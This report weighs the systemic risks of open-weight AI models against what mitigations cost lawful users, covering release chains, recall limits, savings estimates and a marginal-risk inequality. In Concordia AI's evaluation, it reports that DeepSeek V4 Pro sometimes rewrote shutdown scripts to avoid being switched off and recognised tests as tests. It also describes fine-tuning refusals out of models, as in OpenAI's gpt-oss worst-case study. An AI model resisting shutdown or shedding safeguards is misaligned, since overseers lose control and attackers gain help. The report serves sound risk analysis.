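# Reducing systemic risk from open AI models, and what it costs the people who build on them

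## Open-weight models, their users and the problem of control

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets them by training the model on a vast number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, puts the cost of this training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training and pays only for the computers needed to run the model.

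The usual alternative is hosted access. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and people send requests and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model.

### What a download allows

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can change the model. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, described the main methods in a 2024 report. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. Other methods need no new data: quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of these methods take far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API (Bengio and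 colleagues give GPT-5 as an example), but the customer then works on the company's servers and within the company's limits.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model wherever they like and pass copies to others. A hospital or a bank, for example, can use it on its own machines without sending patients' notes or clients' accounts to the developer.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models open-source, which is usually inaccurate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of the term, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private if the developer cannot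 share it, but the description must be complete. An open-source model is therefore an open-weight model whose licence meets a published standard of openness. Under stricter definitions like this one, the training code and data information must meet the standard too.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, falls between the looser and stricter senses of "open". Its MIT licence would meet the stricter sense because, as Inc. Russia notes, it permits commercial use and modification. But Bengio and colleagues class R1 with the models that offer only their weights for download, not their training data and code. Meta's Llama models meet neither requirement, since their licences carry restrictions and Meta publishes no training code.

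Whether a developer releases a model's training data and code matters less for risk than one might expect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people need the data and code to reproduce a model, but only the weights to repurpose it. Someone could therefore remove a safeguard without having the training data.

### From developer to end user

R1 is a convenient model to follow down the chain, because a good deal happened to it after it left DeepSeek.

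As the developer of R1, DeepSeek chose the training data, safety training, tests and licence, and decided whether to publish the model at all. After publishing R1, DeepSeek no longer controlled it, but still controlled its own website and API and what it would release next.

The hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, comes next. It stores model files and provides them to anyone who requests them. A platform writes its own terms of service and can delete a model that breaches them, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

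A downstream modifier is anyone who further trains or alters a released model. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of R1 that was meant to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive content" (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). It scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The two institutions then published it on five platforms, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. They used their access to the model to add restrictions, which many users outside China would not consider safety measures, but another modifier could use the same access to remove restrictions.

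The deployer is the organisation that runs a model, modified or not, in a product or an internal process. If a hospital installs R1-Safe to summarise medical notes, the hospital decides who may log in, which filters check the requests and answers, what records it keeps, and whether and when to move to a newer version. A cloud company that sells access to R1 from its own data centres is also a deployer. The end user, such as a doctor at the hospital, controls what she types and what she does with the answer.

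The same person can fill several roles in this chain. An attacker who downloads the weights to a private machine is the modifier, deployer and end user at once, so no one else stands between that person and the model.

### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, for example through help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or through a loss of human control over the system. Most misuse of language models is on a much smaller scale, such as spam or cheating on an exam. European Union law defines the term "systemic risk" and ties it to a threshold of computing power. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and classify weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use.

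Testers largely agree on which risks to look for. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of a recent open-weight model, covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's own risk policy of December 2026 lists the same risks but combines biology and chemistry. Under that policy, systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which someone runs it, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Tendencies are distinct from capabilities because a model that is able to deceive people may not be inclined to do so.

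Some of the danger has not yet materialized. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Whether a release increases the danger depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

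### Why nobody can recall a release

Model weights are files that anyone who downloads them can copy. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw a month after release, it can take down its own download page and ask hosting platforms to do the same. But it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can put them back online.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the standard cautionary case. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but it "still circulates widely", according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Some developers release models in ways that make removal harder. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to delete it from.

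Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main platforms is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Size also affects how easily a model can be controlled. NTIA observes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Legal demands can be sent to the operators of those centres, but a small model running on a laptop has no such operator.

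The same problem limits updates. The provider of a hosted model can fix a fault for every user by changing the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Lawful deployers may be slow to do so because a new version can break a working product, and attackers have good reason to keep the faulty one. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, published with the company's open-weight models in August 2025, acknowledges that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

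A developer that withholds weights too cautiously can correct the mistake by publishing them later, but it cannot take back weights it published too early.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others, called service-layer safeguards, are separate software on the provider's machines. They include filters that screen incoming questions, programs that check answers, monitors that detect suspicious patterns, and rules that suspend accounts. Someone who downloads the weights does not receive this software. Even if the developer published a filter's code alongside the model, a user could run the model without it.

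Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails. When testers attacked the model's defences and adapted their attacks as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of loss of control, the model sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

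DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, though Concordia AI states that the company had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings. The model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test, so the 40% figure may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. More importantly, Concordia AI tested the model through an API, as a black box. The unguarded condition therefore shows what happens when nobody adds filters, but not what an attacker could achieve by retraining the weights.

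Under its December policy, DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Candidates for download must be tested without service-level safeguards, so a good result for the chatbot on DeepSeek's website is no longer enough for the company to publish the model's weights.

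### What the measures cost, and whom

Developers and regulators can try to lower systemic risk by changing the training data, the weights, the way a model is released, or the obligations of those who use it afterwards. Each of these changes can take something away from lawful users. The losses are of eight kinds, illustrated by the examples below.

| Cost | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | A vaccine laboratory finds that the model knows little virology | The developer removed dangerous biology from the training data |
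| Wrongful refusals | A security team asks for help in testing its own network and the model declines | Refusal training |
| Harder customisation | A hospital fine-tunes the model on medical notes and it learns them badly | Weights built to resist modification |
| Delay | A university waits months while a few vetted testers use the model | Staged release |
| Loss of the download | A bank that must keep its data in-house can reach the new model only on the developer's servers | Withheld weights |
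| Extra safety work | A start-up has to build and test filters of its own | Service-layer safeguards that do not travel |
| Legal duties | A firm that retrains a model must establish which rules now apply to it and document the change | Regulation |
| Uncertainty | A software company cannot tell whether it will be able to download the next version | Release policies that depend on future tests |

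Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains to developers who build on DeepSeek's models that, under the company's policy, a model may be approved for its own servers but remain unavailable for independent installation. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy, but developers already face uncertainty about whether it will. The harm from losing access would depend on the alternatives, and Inc. Russia expects companies that need to keep confidential data in-house to turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others.

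The developer pays some of the costs itself, for evaluations, data filtering and the staff who review each release. Liu reports that DeepSeek now has an ethics committee of at least seven members, which must approve the release of weights for its more capable models. DeepSeek pays for the committee's time, but if the committee's deliberations delay a release, everyone who had planned to use the model has to wait.

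Deployers may also have to bear safety costs that the developer has not. OpenAI tells developers and enterprises that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted products. This is not simply cost-shifting, since only the deployer can run a filter on its own machines, but many deployers may each end up building much the same filter. Customising a model can add to the work, because a careful deployer has to test again after every change. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and that standard evaluations often fail to catch this.

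The burdens a safeguard places on attackers should be counted separately from those it places on lawful users. A safeguard is meant to make misuse slower, more expensive or less reliable, and the more it hinders an attacker the better. With open weights, however, the attacker can remove it. Suppose a model's refusal training sometimes makes it turn away legitimate questions about poisons. A would-be poisoner can fine-tune the refusals away. A pharmacist with a question about overdoses has neither the skill nor the wish to retrain a language model, so she leaves the safeguard in place and keeps running into refusals. A safeguard that attackers can remove may therefore burden only the lawful users who keep it.

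Safeguards that can be removed may still prevent some misuse, because many people who might misuse a model don't know how to retrain one. Bengio and colleagues think that many users will lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But NTIA points out that someone who has removed them can freely distribute the altered model, so one skilled person can supply any number of unskilled ones. Platforms can delete the altered copies they find, but this too mainly stops casual misusers.

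A removable safeguard protects against people who would misuse a model if it were easy but give up when it takes some effort. It is very hard to find out how many such people there are, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on other people's machines. For the same reason, the developer cannot tell how many legitimate users, such as pharmacists, also gave up.

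## What downstream users gain from open weights

When a mitigation limits an open-weight model, users can lose at most what they gain from the model. Money is the easiest of these gains to measure.

### Prices and savings

Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The developer of a closed model, one whose weights stay private, decides who may sell access to it. Any company with enough computing power can sell access to an open-weight model, so sellers compete on price.

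Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models from many providers. They found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, an open model, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft selling access to GPT-5, a closed one. In the summer of 2025, a million tokens cost an average of $1.86 from closed models and $0.23 from open ones, 87% less.

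The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. In early 2024, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test. A year later, it took 13. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue simulated what buyers would save by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and better on a standard test. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's use to it. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and how they chose among suitable open models. They applied the median, about 71%, to an estimate of the whole market in 2025 and estimated savings of $24.8 billion a year.

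Buyers did not save that $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were already saving people only between $350 million and $1.23 billion, which is how much more users would have spent if the models had disappeared and they had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The savings were small partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models are cheap too.

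The smaller estimate is the better guide to what users in 2025 would have lost if open models had vanished. It is probably too low, because it leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines, and it assumes that closed providers would not raise their prices after losing their cheapest competitors. Both estimates extrapolate from a platform that has about 1% of the market and whose customers are unusually willing to switch.

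Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In the foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, he tells members that the findings have major implications for them.

### Adoption in 2026

Open models now handle a far larger share of the traffic than they did in Nagle and Yue's data. Marchandon reported newer OpenRouter figures for Reuters in November 2026, in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Vercel and Databricks, which also give customers access to many models, have published their own data. Vercel's appear in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, and Blake (2026) summarised Databricks's in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

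| Platform | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, summer 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| Vercel, end of 2025 | 7% | – | Banyan Hill |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | Banyan Hill |
| Databricks, July 2026 | 7% | – | Blake |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 31% | – | Blake |

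Each company counts only its own customers, and the shares can change quickly. Vercel's share was 56% in August (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*), so it rose 15 points in a month.

The September figures for OpenRouter and Vercel imply that an open token cost 86% to 88% less than a closed one, nearly the same gap as in 2025. Buyers have moved to open models even though the price gap did not widen. This suggests that some had been using closed models out of habit or caution, though open models also improved over the year.

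Capgemini, a consulting firm that earns money by helping companies adopt AI, surveyed 500 executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Marchandon reports that nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year, and that 59% had spent significantly more on AI than they expected. Half would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price. In an earlier Capgemini survey, described in Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*, three-quarters of executives preferred proprietary models. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results don't show that executives changed their minds.

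*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) also found growth in downloads. It tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, whose cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Lambert and Brand campaign for more investment in open models, but they acknowledge the limits of their data. Automated software tests can download the same model repeatedly, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may add only one download to the count.

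### Revolut's coding bill

In April 2026, the British digital bank Revolut began running GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for about 2,000 engineers. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* reported that David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, said its bill was a tenth of what it had spent on Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the cost at $0.30 per million tokens, on 56 Nvidia B200 chips.

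The token price is plausible. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, an outside benchmark of a related model on the same chip, gives a token price of $0.17 to $0.26 at rental prices. Renting 56 chips at those prices would cost roughly $0.85 million to $1.3 million a year, or about $425 to $640 a year per engineer. Abitbol said some engineers had previously spent $1,000 to $10,000 a month.

The 90% saving is harder to verify. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* applies it both to total spending and to the price per token. Both can be true only if engineers use about as many tokens as before, but Revolut removed its token limits so that they could use more. The figure is also Revolut's own, and Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* warns that it may leave out some cloud, staff and monitoring costs. Revolut's engineers cut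 the time GLM took to start answering from about 14 seconds to 1.7 seconds, but a smaller company might not have the staff to do the same.

Revolut also reports that its engineers spend 60% less time writing code, but it has not separated the effect of the new model from that of removing the token limits. In OpenAI's marketing page *How Revolut raises ambition without lowering the bar*, Abitbol credits Codex, a closed product, with cutting coding time by 30% to 60%. Revolut's experience is therefore better evidence that open weights save money than that they make programmers faster.

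### Gains that prices miss

Some organisations would use an open model even if it cost more. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company might have no capable model at all without open weights, and a comparison of token prices would miss that loss. Revolut likewise keeps its code and its engineers' requests inside the bank. It runs GLM in the United States and sends nothing to the model's developer, Z.ai, though Digitalic points out that users cannot verify how the model was trained.

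Open weights also let people use a model offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open source and chose these examples to make its case. The examples still show why market price is a poor measure of value, since few companies would build a product for so few customers.

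Researchers need the weights for work that a hosted model does not allow. Someone studying how a model arrives at an answer has to examine the calculations inside it, but a typical API returns little more than text. Weights also let another team repeat an experiment on the same model years later, even if the provider has changed or retired the hosted version. Safety researchers need them to test how easily an attacker could retrain a model to drop its refusals, because they have to retrain the model themselves to find out.

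The last of these gains is independence from a single supplier. Digitalic reports that in June 2026 a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks, and customers who relied on them had to stop work. Nobody can switch off weights that a company already holds. But the company still depends on the developer for the next version, and the choice of developers is narrow. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of the new modified models uploaded in February 2026 were based on a single family, Alibaba's Qwen.

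Nagle and Yue leave all of these gains out of their totals. They think the value of open models as a basis for fine-tuning and as a source of knowledge for other developers may exceed the savings they measured, but nobody has yet estimated that value.

### Why savings are not welfare

The $24.8 billion also overstates what society would gain. In the simulation, everyone uses as many tokens as before and pays less for them. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to a lack of competition among sellers of closed models. If they are right, most of the saving would move from the sellers' profits to the buyers. Society gains more when lower prices let people do things they could not afford before, as when Revolut's engineers stopped rationing their tokens. The simulation does not include this extra use.

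Buyers may also have good reasons to pay more. A large provider gives them someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, and a firm that has spent months adapting its software to one model would have to adapt it again if it switched. Suppose a firm could save $50,000 a year by switching but considers the closed provider's reliability worth $60,000. Switching would leave it worse off, yet the simulation would count a gain of $50,000. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this problem and say they cannot separate such preferences from habit or ignorance.

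Studies of open-source software are an imperfect way to fill the gaps. Economists have valued that software by asking what users would otherwise pay for a proprietary substitute. But software usually costs very little to run once written, while every answer from a large model takes time on expensive chips. Volunteers also write and repair much open-source software, whereas all of the heavily used open models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies. The benefits therefore last only as long as those companies are willing to pay for training new models and then give them away.

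### How many users need the most capable models

How much downstream users lose from a restriction also depends on which models it covers. If most users need only models well below the frontier, a rule limited to frontier models, the most capable of the day, would preserve most of the gains.

Interconnects argues that companies mostly look for a model that does a particular task well enough. A model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone, for example, does not need to be able to find flaws in software. Download counts support this view. Lambert and Brand, who work for Interconnects, found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. By May 2026, people and programs had downloaded one small Qwen model 207 million times, compared with 25 million for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the very large models.

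Hosted traffic, by contrast, favours large models. In June 2025 DeepSeek's two large models, V3 and R1, handled as much as 76% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand recorded on OpenRouter. Automated tests also inflate download counts, especially for small models. Larger models are clearly better at coding. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, tested several models on the same 64 programming tasks. A model small enough for a single chip solved about a third of them, while a frontier model solved 40. The largest open model matched the frontier model but needed a machine with eight B200 chips.

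The projected savings depend on large models too. In Nagle and Yue's simulation, much of the switching was to a few large models, including R1, V3 and Kimi K2. A rule that stopped companies from releasing models of that class would therefore threaten a larger share of the savings than of the downloads.

Even so, a rule that covered only frontier models would put only part of the gain at risk. It would not affect the cassava model, and most people who run a small model on a laptop would not notice it. Revolut could keep the version of GLM it already has, and would lose only the improvements in any later versions the rule blocked. That loss would grow over time, since Revolut has already replaced its first version of GLM with a newer one.

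A rule's effect on downstream users also depends on its capability threshold. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a rule that covered only models more capable than any already available would spare most open releases. If regulators instead set a fixed threshold, more open models would cross it every year, and the rule would gradually come to cover the models that ordinary users depend on.

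## How to compare the risk removed with the cost imposed

A mitigation can prevent only the harm that a release would otherwise add, so any comparison of risks with costs has to start from this marginal risk. For example, if a model answers a question about a disease with facts that are also on Wikipedia, a safeguard that blocks the answer inconveniences a student but doesn't stop anyone who wants to misuse those facts.

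### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency would use the same model differently.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
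3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. The comparison can be with web search, older software or a closed model, but the analyst has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

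Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse. The first was using software to find security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, but so had defenders, who also have better access to their own systems. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate this work, and rated the marginal risk as low. The second was making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, but people could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the adapted model with others who had no technical skill. Some victims were already known, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. The researchers rated this marginal risk as considerable.

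They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They concluded only that those six studies did not by themselves show that open models increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. An incomplete study does not show that open models are safe, either. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, so they deserve credit for drawing the narrower conclusion.

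The method has held up better than the 2024 ratings. The low rating for finding security flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The attackers were researchers, and exploiting a flaw that a published fix reveals is easier than finding one unaided. Even so, the analysis needs to be repeated before anyone reuses the 2024 rating.

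Marginal risk has since become a standard idea. NTIA used it in its 2024 report, and DeepSeek now compares its models with reference models before release. The evidence has improved less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

### A test for a single mitigation

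Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the risk against the benefits. A simple inequality can do some of that work. A mitigation pays if

**p × H × s × d > N × c**

- **p** is the chance, in any one year, that someone causes a catastrophe with the help of a model as capable as this one.
- **H** is the harm such a catastrophe would do, in dollars, including a value for lives lost.
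- **s** is the share of that risk that depends on this release, because attackers could not get the same help elsewhere.
- **d** is the share of the added risk that the mitigation removes, even after attackers have tampered with the model.
- **N** is the number of lawful users whom the mitigation affects.
- **c** is the average yearly cost to each of them.

The product p × H is the expected harm in a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. The other two terms on the left reduce p × H to the part a particular mitigation can prevent.

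The following numbers are invented. Suppose H is $100 billion, s is 0.2 and d is 0.5. The release then adds a fifth of the risk, and the mitigation removes half of that fifth. If the mitigation costs each of 100,000 users $50 a year, the total cost is $5 million a year.

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the mitigation prevents an expected $1 million of harm a year and isn't worth its annual cost of $5 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents $10 million, twice its cost. The benefit equals the cost at 1 in 2,000.

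Small changes in the other terms matter just as much. If someone publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard stripped out and d falls to 0.25, the break-even chance doubles to 1 in 1,000. The average cost can also conceal an uneven distribution of losses. The same $5 million could come from 1,000 virologists who lose $5,000 each while everyone else loses nothing. The developer might then do better to exempt the virologists than to drop the mitigation. The developer's own spending also belongs on the right-hand side.

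Now suppose that, four months after the release, another company publishes an equally capable model with no protection. From then on attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so s drops to zero. The mitigation has worked for only a third of the year, so its benefit falls from $10 million to about $3.3 million. If users still pay the full $5 million, the mitigation costs more than it saves.

Lawful users may not bear this cost for the full year, however, because they can also switch to the unprotected model. If they all switched at once, their cost would also fall by two-thirds, and the mitigation's benefit would again exceed its cost. In practice, the rival model's arrival ends the benefit sooner than the cost, because an attacker can switch with one download, while a company that has built a product on the first model may need months.

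### How long before an equal model appears

Outsiders have measured the lag between closed and open models several times, so how long s will last is easier to estimate than p or H. If a company wants to publish a model that matches the best closed ones, the lag is a rough guide to how soon an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It thinks its method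 tends to understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models.

For cyberattacks alone, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

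AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

These differences are large enough to change the answer in the invented example, where the mitigation costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of harm over a full year:

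| Months until an equal open model | Estimates that give this lag | Harm prevented in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Epoch AI, all capabilities; AISI, short cyber tasks; CAISI, cyber | $3.3 million |
| 6 | Epoch AI, stricter criterion; CAISI, all capabilities | $5.0 million |
| 7 | AISI, simulated network attacks; Epoch AI, upper cyber estimate | $5.8 million |
| 10 | AISI, upper estimate for 2025 | $8.3 million |

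For a developer whose model trails the closed ones, as Z.ai's does, the relevant measure is the model's lead over the next-best open model, not its lag behind closed models. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from November 2025. Without GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested would have been about three months further behind the closed models.

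An average lag can also mislead when one model makes an unusually large advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest closed models. The first company to publish weights at that level would have a larger s than the average lag suggests, and the release would be more dangerous.

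An equally capable model elsewhere does not always bring s to zero. A closed model is a substitute only for attackers who can get past its safeguards. Price also matters: a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much risk the release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They further trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not publish the modified weights.

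They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

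The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often only slightly. On tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On hacking challenges it scored below o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

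Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though the company also considered possible attacks and the available safeguards. The study suggested that s was small and showed that d for refusal training is close to zero against such an attacker, since the modified model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. We cannot get p or H from test scores.

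OpenAI was studying its own product and wanted to release it, so the study's possible biases matter. The researchers did not modify the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, against the company's interest. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer, since a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

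The comparison also soon became outdated. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152. If OpenAI had repeated the study that month with K2.6 as the baseline, it could have approved a much more capable model and still reported a small marginal risk.

### Small increments and a moving baseline

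The most common criticism of marginal risk is that small increases can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that such increases, repeated indefinitely, could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the boiling frog, since the total risk can keep rising while each new model seems little riskier than the latest ones. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own approach and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

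The test can work for many small risks if they are all counted together. Ten releases that each add a little risk may also each bring benefits, and preventing all ten can still do more harm than good. The test fails when every developer takes the others' releases as given and counts only the risk its own release adds.

Suppose five companies each have an equally capable model ready to publish, and share the 100,000 users of the earlier example. Each reasons that the other four will publish anyway, so its own s is zero and no mitigation is worthwhile. But a rule that bound all five would have an s of 0.2. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it would prevent $10 million of harm at a cost of $5 million. Without such a rule, the companies would miss this net benefit even though each had calculated correctly.

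*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that companies might behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. At least one company's policy could allow this reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind formally allows itself to justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors.

A regulator should calculate s for everyone whom a rule would bind, and count a model as available elsewhere only if the rule would not cover it. For a single country, s may still be small, because companies abroad can publish models that domestic companies cannot. A developer acting alone can at least compare its releases with a fixed baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open release against the developer's previous one.

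It also helps to state the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

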